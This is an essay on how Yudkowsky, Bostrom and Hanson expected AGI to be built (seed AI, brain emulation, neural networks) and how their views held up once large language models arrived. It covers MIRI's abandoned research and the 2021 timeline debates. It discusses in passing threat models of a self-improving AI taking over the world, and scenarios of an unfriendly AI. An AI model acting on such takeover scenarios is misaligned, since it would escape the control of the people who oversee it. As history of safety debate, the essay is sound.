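# How early AI risk writers have revised or defended their expected routes to AGI since 2020

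## What routes did early AI risk writers expect, and what happened instead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do about the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Between about 2000 and 2016, a small group of writers argued that such machines were coming and that their arrival could be catastrophic, or at least transform the world. Most of these writers also had views about the route, meaning the technical method people would first use to get there. Some had in mind a program that its designers understood and that would rewrite itself, while others had in mind computer copies of human brains. Today's leading systems were instead built by training very large neural networks on human text, which few of the early writers had expected.

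Three early AI risk writers matter most here. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on how to build a benevolent AI at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, disputed much of the danger. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on a blog over whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

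### The candidate routes

A seed AI is a program of modest ability whose makers understand how it works and give it the means to examine and rewrite its own code. If the rewritten version is a better programmer than the original, it can find improvements that the original could not, and the process repeats. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, Yudkowsky, who is closely tied to the discussion site, coined the term, and the key to success is creating adequate starting conditions. Bostrom compared the idea with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it. As Bostrom read Turing, the child machine would keep a more or less fixed architecture and fill it with learned content, whereas a seed AI would go on to redesign the architecture itself. If the redesigning went on long enough, the program might pass from below human level to far above it in a short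 time, which Bostrom and others call an intelligence explosion.

Brain emulation would copy a mind that already exists. Technicians would preserve a person's brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them under microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. If all went well, the program would think and act as the scanned person would. Hanson calls such a program an "em". The route is attractive because nobody has to work out how thought arises. Engineers would need to know only what the brain's small components do, though they would also need much better scanners and computers than were available when these writers took up the idea.

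A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights rather than hand-written rules. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A large language model (LLM) is a large network trained first to predict what comes next in text, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving a network mainly by using more computing power, data and weights, with little change to the underlying design.

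These routes differ greatly in what their builders must understand. Whoever writes a seed AI needs something like a theory of intelligence, while an emulation team needs only good models of neurons. A team that trains a neural network has to understand the training procedure but may have little idea what the finished weights do.

Bostrom did consider brute computing power as a substitute for insight, but the version he analyzed in 2014 was a rerun of evolution on computers. He estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10^16, and he thought even a century of continued hardware progress would not be enough. A search aimed at intelligence would waste far less effort than evolution did, but he could not say whether it would reduce the computation required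 by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

In the online discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), one commenter made a suggestion about how hard a search for intelligence would be, and the suggestion looks better now than it may have then. The commenter pointed out that the standard way of training neural networks gets information about a great many possible changes from one evaluation, while evolution has to try them out one by one. The commenter thought that this could already save ten orders of magnitude, but did not predict that anyone would reach intelligence by training networks on text.

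### What each writer had committed to

Early writing on AI risk contains forecasts, preferences and scenarios. A forecast is a claim about which route will come first, and events can refute it. A preference is a claim about which route would be safer, and a writer can consistently prefer a route he thinks unlikely. In a scenario, the writer works out what would follow if a certain route came first, without claiming that it will. Later disputes depend on these distinctions, because when a critic quotes a passage as a failed forecast, the author can often describe it, sometimes rightly, as a preference or a scenario.

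Yudkowsky's early texts are mostly plans for an AI he wanted to build. On 18 May 2000 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a text on how to make a self-improving or "seed" AI, and added: "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would require. In his writing on general intelligence, he described intelligence as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another, rather than one simple principle at work. This view fits well with designing the parts deliberately. A 1998 mailing-list reply that appears to be his suggests that he planned to use neural networks as components inside the larger program.

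Yudkowsky evidently thought the seed AI route was open, since he set out to design the program and announced that the theory was in hand, though none of this is a dated forecast that seed AI would beat its rivals. The same assumption shows in his 2008 debate with Hanson. When Hanson described a world of brain emulations, Yudkowsky answered that emulations were a kind of modified human, not AI. He also doubted that anyone could make them several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, asked Hanson when "hand-coded AI" would come into the picture. For Shulman, at least, the natural alternative to a copied brain was a program that people had written. It is fair to say that by 2001 Yudkowsky had committed his own work to building seed AI and, less explicitly, treated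 it as the route to expect.

Hanson's case shows that it can be hard to tell a scenario from a forecast. In a post of 22 November 2008, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he called emulation the AI scenario he understood best and worked through its economics. Investors would hold back while an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, and dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. The leading project would probably be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals, too small a lead to take over the world. The post gave no odds for this scenario. In a note under the post, he added that the argument assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that the scenario's chances against others needed separate treatment.

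By 2016, when he published *The Age of Em*, Hanson was also making a loose forecast. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that emulations were "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition, one on the scale of farming and industry, and placed it within about a century. The book's analysis was still conditional on emulations being the first cheap human-level AI. In that case, Hanson told Klein, humans would retire and grow richer as a group, while most ems would run at about a thousand times human speed for wages that barely covered the cost of their existence. He said he was only trying to describe a likely world, not advocating it.

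Hanson also thought routes other than emulation were worth studying. In an undated research proposal, he distinguished AI based on emulations, AI that grows out of a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and AI that comes from a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. He proposed to spend three years studying the world that steady accumulation would produce, and offered to predict likely outcomes but not to recommend some choices over others. His emulation-first view was therefore a leading guess among several possibilities, though definite enough that events could count against it.

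*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based partly on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. Bostrom did not rank the routes until his later book, *Superintelligence*, which covers five: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, the enhancement of biological brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI might plausibly be the first route to reach true superintelligence, though emulation had some chance of being quicker. Even if emulation research went fast, he judged it fairly likely that AI would still come first, because partial success at copying brains would help produce what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's working principles without reproducing any particular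 brain. He considered biological enhancement feasible but slow, and brain–computer links an unlikely source of superintelligence. He also saw the number of paths as a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed.

Within the AI path, he left the method open and told readers not to expect a blueprint, since none existed. He did say that the system would need a capacity to learn, built into the core design rather than added later, as well as ways to deal with uncertainty and form useful concepts from raw data. He mentioned neural networks as one technique inspired by the brain, but considered it undecided how closely machine intelligence would imitate biology. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that somebody would soon find the right insight and code a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer.

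Some readers took Bostrom to be more specific than this. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* introduces the chapter and describes its AI route as developing intelligent algorithms "by hand". That was a natural interpretation in 2014, but it doesn't fit well with a chapter that puts learning at the centre. The same introduction reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let people pick several. None of the respondents among the hundred most-cited authors in AI picked brain emulation, but 46% of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

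Bostrom's preferences among the routes differ from his ranking of them. He stated those preferences most plainly in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short article published in The Conversation in September 2014. He said nobody knew which path would get there first, and he gave his preferences rather than forecasting the order of arrival. He favoured a mathematical approach from first principles over neuromorphic AI because it would be more likely to force the programmers to understand their creation deeply. He called methods that rely on massive computing power undesirable for the same reason. He thought that perhaps the most attractive course was to enhance human intelligence first and let more competent people oversee the transition. He disliked the other routes because they could succeed without full understanding, which is also a reason to suspect that they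 might succeed sooner, though he did not draw that conclusion in the article.

### From GPT-3 to late 2026

The network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, three years after Bostrom's book, as a critic noted in Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024). In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that made the power of scaling hard to overlook. It had a broadly similar design to GPT-2 from 2019 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in all. It could attempt translation, arithmetic and question answering after seeing a few examples in its input, without separate training for each task. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model with further training for conversation, and a year later it let users create customised versions that could take actions in outside services.

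Developers have since added much more training by trial and error, especially on math and programming problems where a computer can check the answer, and have given the models tools for writing and running code. The leading systems of late 2026, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are still built on large networks that first learned to predict text. None is an emulation of a scanned human brain or grew from a small program whose designers understood in advance how its intelligence would work. Whether this route leads to AGI is still disputed, so a forecast about what will get there first could technically still come true.

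In Bostrom's terms, an LLM is closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI, because people fix the architecture and training supplies nearly all of the content. Its makers can also get it to work without understanding it deeply, which is what Bostrom disliked about the neuromorphic and brute-force routes.

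## What did Yudkowsky actually write about neural networks?

Yudkowsky began complaining about methods that work without deep understanding years before Bostrom did. In posts, comments and book chapters, most of them from 2007 and 2008, he attacked people who hoped to build an intelligence they could not explain, and neural networks were one of his favourite examples. Critics now quote these passages as a failed forecast, while his defenders quote some of the same ones to show that he made no such forecast. Both sides can find support because he usually mentioned neural networks to illustrate points about analogy, ignorance or safety, and didn't spell out what he expected them to achieve.

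### The texts, from 1998 to 2010

The earliest, *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998), is a mailing-list reply of 14 September 1998 to Emmanuel Charpentier, who had suggested copying the brain's network. Charpentier thought that memory, imagination and intuition would emerge from artificial networks, since even very simple ones were already effective at some tasks. Yudkowsky began by defining two schools. In classical AI, a program manipulates symbols according to the rules of abstract thought. He described connectionism, the tradition behind neural networks, as the idea that "you cannot explicitly program intelligence".

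*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007), posted on 20 November 2007, is a parable about people who add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators store a giant table of sums that experts have typed in, and return an error for anything too large. The best authorities expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. Bystanders propose remedies. One wants a calculator as powerful as a human brain, and predicts from the trend in computer hardware that it will arrive on 27 April 2031. Another wants to scan a brain neuron by neuron. The next sees no need for a scan, because neural networks are just like the brain and people can train them without knowing how they work. Yudkowsky wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He was criticizing anyone who tries to get around a missing insight when they should be looking for it.

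MinibearRex (2012), a LessWrong user who reposted Yudkowsky's essays in order, dated the next one to 17 November 2008 in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* In that essay, Yudkowsky explained backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. He said that it worked well on a wide class of real problems and involved deeper mathematics than the simple deductions of older AI programs. He objected to how promoters marketed neural networks, as a revolt against logic and as the answer because logical systems had failed. Yudkowsky replied that logical systems and neural networks were only two designs among a great many, and that the failure of one was no evidence for the other. He added that networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he did not think this alone justified any conclusion.

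The same post describes two systems Yudkowsky respected. One was a robot that learned to run in about a minute, using a network of roughly twenty neurons modelled on biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the network worked. The other was Google's Arabic translator, which a team with no Arabic speakers had built from a huge collection of text. Someone at a conference had called the translator a triumph for the anti-logic side. Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he knew, the team used well-understood algorithms, and that its ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the Deep Blue programmers' weakness at chess.

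A commenter under this post used the name of Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote a 1969 book on the limits of early networks. The commenter argued that even networks with many layers could not reliably tell whether a picture contained one connected object or several. Yudkowsky thought this would be unsurprising, if true, and added the remark that critics quote most often: "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

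In some of those other posts, which are about analogy, Yudkowsky said that a standard artificial network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and asked why nobody compared it to an earthworm's brain. He suggested that brains' abilities might come from the long process of natural selection that shaped them, and not at all from being made of neurons. He also mocked people outside the field for presenting neural networks as a revolutionary new idea when the idea was three decades old and had not produced general intelligence.

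The later dispute is mostly about *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from 7 December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book. In its opening conversation, a man with no technical background asks Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks. "I think emphatically not," Yudkowsky answers. The man protests that they are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

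He then lists five proposals for building AI:

1. Buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Program in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Duplicate the brain from detailed scans.
5. Evolve an AI, using a really huge amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky wrote that all five are ways to convince yourself that you can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He allowed that this belief "is not necessarily false", and said that duplicating the brain and rerunning evolution would eventually succeed, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same of the plan to run neural networks on a supercomputer.

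In a book chapter mainly about safety, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that neural networks had grown more powerful through decades of slow tweaking but were opaque, and that nobody could easily make them less so. He contrasted them with what he called Friendly AI, which is designed to have goals that are reliably good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. The chapter also retells the story of a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs that had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky warned in a note that the story might be apocryphal, but said that failures of this type were a serious concern for anyone building and testing networks. Colin Allen, in a reply printed with another Yudkowsky chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, singled out Yudkowsky's remark that early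 believers in intelligent neural networks had engaged in "wishful thinking".

The last text is a spoken answer from 2010, probably from the session in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Yudkowsky said that most work billed as artificial general intelligence failed immediately. He called this a selection effect, because a sane academic with a good partial solution would call it plain AI to protect his reputation. One of his defenders later took this as a sign that he was unwilling to dismiss the machine learning of the time. This is weak evidence, because he was talking about the people who advertise AGI projects and did not mention neural networks.

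### What the texts support

Readers have found four claims in these passages: that neural networks cannot produce AGI, that resembling the brain is no evidence that a design will work, that neural networks will not produce AGI soon without a theory of intelligence, and that they are too opaque to be made safe. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

Yudkowsky did not say that neural networks cannot produce AGI, though he did say this about other methods. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he wrote that the older, symbol-based kind of AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer as big as the moon. Three weeks later he wrote that evolution would succeed with a computer of that size. He never put neural networks in either group. In another 2008 post, he noted that a certain kind of network is mathematically equivalent to a simple form of Bayesian reasoning, the standard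 way of updating probabilities on evidence. He thought any messy method that worked would turn out to have a similar underlying structure, which implies that a network could work for reasons its designers had missed. Given what he wrote a year later about scanning and evolution, he can't have meant the sentence from *Artificial Addition* about ideas that won't work literally, though it does sound like a flat prohibition.

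Yudkowsky repeatedly wrote that resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect a design to work. Keenan (2008), in *Thinking is harder than you know*, took him to be making roughly this point, cautioning against relying too much on the brain as a model. Keenan partly disagreed, because studying how the brain processes sound had already shown that we locate a sound's source partly by tiny differences in when it reaches each ear, which nobody would have guessed from what hearing feels like.

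Yudkowsky correctly wrote that no law makes two things share a second property because they share a first, but an optimist about neural networks didn't need such a law. The brain is generally intelligent, and it learns by adjusting connections among a great many simple units. That should have raised, at least somewhat, the odds that an artificial system of the same broad kind could be generally intelligent too, even if the details differed. His voodoo doll comparison is therefore much weaker against people who thought the resemblance made networks a reasonable bet than against those who thought it proved networks would work, where it is a good argument.

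There is also good evidence that he did not expect neural networks to reach AGI without a theory of intelligence. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he compared the problem to building a flying machine, which he said requires a concept of aerodynamic lift. He complained that the connectionists could not take him step by step through the mental operations that would produce intelligence, and concluded that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified. These doubts are about whether the method would work at all, apart from whether the result would be safe.

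Some of Yudkowsky's defenders try to soften this by pointing out that the people who built modern networks understood a good deal about training them. They did, and his remarks about the Google translator show that he counted knowledge of the algorithm as real understanding. But he also wanted the connectionists to explain how the finished system would think, which the developers of language models could not do before they built them and still can't. Another defence is that he meant large networks running a fixed procedure, not networks that acquire new procedures through training. This is hard to believe, because he had explained backpropagation to his readers only three weeks earlier.

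Yudkowsky did not give a date. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he ridiculed people who said that AI was thirty years away and that safety theory could therefore wait. By his count, it had taken seventeen years to get from the first simple networks to backpropagation, a step that looked in hindsight like an afternoon's work. He took this to show how slowly and unpredictably mathematical ideas arrive. The claim that networks would not reach AGI "soon" therefore fairly describes his attitude to the method, but he wasn't claiming that AGI itself was far off.

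Hanson questioned the emphasis on theory at the time, commenting under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that some systems are simply a mass of details and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. The next day he described a long walk on which he had tried to work out why he believed that so much of the problem would reduce to large insights, a belief he evidently knew was important.

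A reader made a more direct objection when MinibearRex reposted the essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. The objection, which didn't depend on knowing about language models, was that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform the alternatives. The reader said Yudkowsky was entitled to his preferences and to a view about what would most likely work, but was overstating them as certainties.

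The texts mostly support the claim that networks are too opaque to be made safe. When the man in the 2008 conversation suggests building AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replies that even if this were possible, nobody could predict a good outcome, and for all anyone knew the AI would "slaughter orphans". The chapter makes the same point more soberly, but it says only that networks cannot "easily" be made transparent, which leaves some room. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he called a neural network "more analyzable" than an old-fashioned symbolic program, because more of its thinking happens on a chip where he could look at it and less depends on a human typing in facts. He also judged safety by the standard of his own Friendly AI proposal, which required a system to preserve its goals precisely through many rounds of rewriting itself. He had good grounds for saying that neural networks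 could not meet that standard, but this doesn't rule out making them safe in some other way.

### How people read the texts now

In 2023 Yarrow Bouchard asked on LessWrong when, how and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Bouchard compared the scornful passages from 2008 with a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2023. In the talk, Yudkowsky guessed that producing something smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. One person who replied suspected that the turning point was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, based partly on having once heard someone who had worked at MIRI say that the result surprised Yudkowsky.

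Bouchard also remembered a Facebook discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017. As Bouchard recalled it, Yudkowsky granted that the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) was evidence he had to take into account, but still did not think neural networks were the royal road to AGI. Bouchard believed, less confidently, that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard dated the discussion to around 2015 or 2016 and repeated the claim about symbolic AI, this time without hedging.

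If the recollection is accurate, it would be important evidence that Yudkowsky explicitly ranked the routes, and ranked them wrongly, when deep learning was already winning. But it rests on Bouchard's memory alone. Bouchard did not supply the post and had forgotten the name of the group by 2023. The part about symbolic AI also fits badly with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about such systems and a computer the size of the moon, though he may have changed his mind since then or meant something broader by the term. The recollection is very weak evidence until somebody finds the discussion.

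The best-known answer to Bouchard came from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had written at length about scaling. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks can work. He mainly objected that they were black boxes and would be extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with power over humanity. He was wrong about the timing, as he has since admitted. Gwern added that nearly everyone made the same mistake, because neural networks in 2008 were astonishingly unimpressive, and even their most enthusiastic promoters had little to show beyond winning a contest on handwritten digits.

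Another participant thought Gwern had understated what was already visible. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton had described a network that compressed images of handwritten characters into a layer of a few dozen neurons and learned to reconstruct them from it. It learned from unlabelled images, so researchers could train it on a great deal of data, and a small second network could then learn to name the characters from the compressed version. That is a long way from a system that converses, and I would not expect it to have changed a sceptic's mind, but it suggests that there was more to notice than Gwern allowed.

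Gwern's account is right about the chapter and the opening conversation of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. It is less accurate about *Artificial Addition* and the rest of the December 2008 post, where Yudkowsky doubted that people could get such methods to work at all. Calling the mistake one of timing also concedes that he was wrong about what networks needed. He set no date for AGI in these texts, so he could only have been wrong about when networks would succeed by expecting them to need something they did not. The obvious candidate is the theory of intelligence he kept asking for.

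Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who published a long critique of Yudkowsky in 2023, listed him among those who had not expected intelligence to emerge from neural networks. Pope added that, more precisely, Yudkowsky had dismissed an argument for that conclusion based on an analogy with the brain. A commenter replied that this was still a misrepresentation and that Yudkowsky's 2008 argument had aged well. The commenter said that how a network is organised matters a great deal, and that someone who planned only to make a network wider would not have reached AGI. Pope answered that other evidence showed Yudkowsky had been dubious about neural networks, and that the people who based their optimism on the brain had been right to do so.

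Pope is right on the substance, though the passage he chose is weak evidence for his point. Yudkowsky could dismiss a bad argument for neural networks and still expect them to succeed, but over two years he dismissed one argument after another and never offered a better one. Another critic, who had collected the passages, asked whether they were more likely to have been written by someone who expected neural networks to work or by someone who did not. The second is clearly more likely. Even Yudkowsky's defender in that discussion agreed that the passages were evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what would work.

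In discussing Yudkowsky's flying machine example, one critic pointed out that the Montgolfier brothers built a hot-air balloon that flew, even though they wrongly believed that smoke lifted it. They had watched fabric rise over a fire, and they could build, test and try again. This is a good counterexample to what Yudkowsky said about lift, and it is close to how people developed large language models. Defenders can reply that training such models takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is roughly what one would expect if building without understanding is inefficient. That is fair, but Yudkowsky had discouraged people from hitting the problem with what he called "a really big rock", and models trained with an affordable amount of data and computing power turned out to do a great deal.

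In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky was largely attacking the marketing of neural networks. He praised the mathematics, complained that the promoters had left it out, and spent most of the post on their false choice between logic and networks. Some readers think he attacked only the marketing, but in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he criticized the plan itself, listing a supercomputer running neural networks among ways to fool yourself. His "no fan of neurons" remark doesn't settle much either way, because he made it in passing to someone even more hostile to networks, and a person can dislike a technology and still expect it to win.

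Another defence is that Yudkowsky may have privately expected neural networks to succeed but kept quiet because he thought them dangerous. The critic who had collected the passages answered that he could then have said nothing, rather than mocking the people who were right. He could also have published a hash, a string of characters that commits an author to a hidden text without revealing it, and released the text later. A defender replied that it is reasonable to take credit away from people who make wrong predictions, but less so from people who make none. That rule is sensible, and it defends Yudkowsky against the charge that he declared AGI from neural networks impossible, since he didn't, but it is a much weaker defence against the charge that he told people they needed a theory first. Critics such as Jacob Cannell go further and argue that the error carries over into his other conclusions.

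### The nightmare scenario

One passage in the 2008 chapter looks very different from the rest. Yudkowsky described neural networks as opaque and evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, as unpredictable. He then compared the situation to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had failed to foresee what later systems would require. In his "nightmare scenario", people would have a catalogue of "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that combine to produce an unfriendly AI, but nobody could use them to build a Friendly one without redoing three decades of work from scratch.

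This warning can be read as foresight. Yudkowsky had named neural networks a few sentences earlier, so it was clear which techniques he meant, and he thought they would be a problem because their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. Neural networks did become far more powerful, and researchers published many of the important methods. Companies have used neural networks to build systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain. In 2023 Gwern quoted Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, as saying that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do". Someone who took the chapter seriously in 2008 would have been less surprised by this than most people.

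But Yudkowsky attached no probability or date to the scenario, and readers would expect a chapter in a book about global catastrophes to list bad cases. He gave evolutionary programming as much attention as neural networks, and it has not become the main route. He also described several techniques combining, but what happened was closer to one technique being scaled up enormously. Elsewhere in the chapter, he said that the knowledge needed to tackle Friendly AI appeared to exist already, scattered across fields such as decision theory and evolutionary psychology. A reader who used his work in 2008 to decide which research to fund or join would have looked for people who could combine that knowledge, and would probably have avoided anyone who wanted to train bigger networks.

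The second half of the scenario is also unresolved, because Yudkowsky and his critics still disagree about whether people can make neural networks safe or will have to start again with something else. That the networks became powerful doesn't settle this. So I would give him credit for seeing a real danger and explaining how it could arise, but not for predicting that it would. The passage is strong evidence against the claim that he thought neural networks could never lead to AGI, because he could hardly have had nightmares about techniques he was sure would fail.

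## What has Yudkowsky conceded since 2020, and what has he not?

Since 2020 Yudkowsky has admitted to two failures related to his expected route to AGI. He and his colleagues at MIRI looked for an alternative to neural networks that would be easier to make safe, and did not find one. He also underestimated how far large language models would go. He doesn't think either failure makes advanced AI less dangerous. He made these admissions in passing, in a strategy update and several podcasts, so people often quote them as though he had admitted to more.

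### The search for another foundation

In 2017 MIRI started several lines of research, most of them unpublished, into what it called "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director and later Yudkowsky's co-author, explained the aim in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). He wanted a practical basis for AI that people could align, meaning AI whose goals they could reliably shape, and he wanted it not to depend on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

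Soares wrote that by December 2020 the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They also felt they were moving too slowly for when they thought AGI might arrive. He preferred to give up on the project and look for others with a real chance of getting the first AGI built on foundations that people could align.

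These projects had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and it expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020. Their failure is evidence against the hope that a small group could produce a more transparent kind of AI in time. It is weaker evidence about what Yudkowsky expected other people to build, because someone who thought neural networks were winning might have started this project to prevent that. But he must have thought in 2017 that there was still enough chance of changing the route to make trying worthwhile.

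Soares added that he and Yudkowsky had lost confidence in their own project but had not gained any in other people's. MIRI said its next work would probably not resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the failed work. Other theoretical research continued, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be false. So in 2020 Yudkowsky gave up on a research programme, but he still believed that safe AI would need much better theory.

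In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled Soares's verdict and said it should drop any old belief or strategy associated with the institute that turned out to be wrong. In an online discussion of MIRI's record, one participant agreed with a critic that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. The participant said that before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had expected the winning approach to be neither old-fashioned symbolic AI nor neural networks. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that those were only two designs among a great many, which fits this account better than Bouchard's recollection that he leaned towards symbolic AI.

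### Still expecting something else in 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of chat logs in which Yudkowsky argued with others who worked on AI risk. They included Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI; and Carl Shulman, who had taken part in the 2008 debate. GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, so everyone in these conversations knew what scaling could do.

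In one of the logs, Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to get AGI that weren't "just scaling up Stack More Layers". "Stack More Layers" is a joke among researchers about making networks deeper instead of thinking of something new. His remark is much better evidence of what he expected than the lost Facebook discussion, because the text survives and he wrote it when scaling was already the obvious alternative.

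Yudkowsky said this while attacking a way of forecasting AGI. In a 2020 report, Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train a network as capable as a person, using the brain and evolution as guides, and then asked when somebody could afford it. Yudkowsky's example of such an estimate was a network with 3 × 10^14 weights, trained for 10^13 steps at 10^16 operations per step, for a total of 10^29 operations. He argued that nobody would forecast an AI's power consumption from a human's, because we know in detail how people and computers use energy. He thought the link between a brain's computation and an AGI's was just as loose, and only looked tighter because nobody knew how the first AGI would work.

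He developed the argument in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", a December 2021 essay written largely as an imaginary dialogue. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and projected human-level AI for about 2010, and ends with Cotra's report, which put the median at about 2050. Yudkowsky argued that the method fails whatever date it produces, because a new technique can change the computation required by a huge factor and nobody can tell from the brain when one will arrive. He admitted that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050, and he did not conclude that AGI was far away.

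Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that if AGI arrived around 2040, people would get there by a path Cotra did not know how to take, but that if it arrived in 2025, they might use a path some researchers already knew. He therefore left some room for existing methods. However, his argument that outsiders cannot know how the first AGI will use computation is also a reason to distrust his own specific ideas about it, and he did not give readers enough detail to judge why those ideas should be an exception.

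Shulman pressed Yudkowsky on whether evidence from animals counts against scaling. If bigger brains reliably produce more intelligence, whales and elephants might be expected to have evolved something like human minds. Shulman pointed to claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is about 0.6 for scientists and doctors but only about 0.2 for simple manual jobs. For an elephant or an orca, which has no hands, it might be 0.1 or even 0.05. Intelligence would then benefit such animals four to ten times less, and selection for more of it would have been weak. On this account, the lack of brilliant elephants is little evidence of what a bigger brain or network could do.

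Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether AI would improve smoothly or in a jump. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like most other technologies, while Yudkowsky was in effect saying it would be like nuclear weapons. Christiano considered a case like that, where someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage, the outer limit of what was plausible. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky disagreed and thought the history of technology favoured a jump. GPT-4 soon gave them some evidence about both scaling and jumps.

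### Before and after GPT-4

Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Quintin Pope responded with a critique, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). As Pope understood him, Yudkowsky apparently thought that current approaches, meaning training on text followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), would not scale to AGI and were too unreliable to contribute much to the economy. But he thought that with so much new money coming in, somebody might stumble on a method that worked really well, and the world would end shortly afterwards.

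Pope was much more optimistic about the existing methods. He replied that people had already tried many ways of getting good performance out of computers, including alarming-sounding ones such as training networks directly to learn faster. Later events have not clearly settled this disagreement, because today's systems are still language models but get far more reinforcement learning than those of early 2023.

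Yudkowsky made his clearest concession in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman at the end of March 2023. He said he had not believed that stacking more transformer layers would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. He concluded that he had been wrong about what stacking more layers would do, so he did not know what GPT-5 would be capable of and wanted to avoid making the same mistake again.

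Critics have cited this as a confession that Yudkowsky used to think neural networks would not work. Gwern, who had defended him against Bouchard, asked where Yudkowsky had said that. As Gwern read the transcript, Yudkowsky had only doubted that deep learning, the latest of several waves of neural network research, would get from early successes such as AlphaGo to AGI. He could still have believed that some kind of neural network would one day work and be unsafe.

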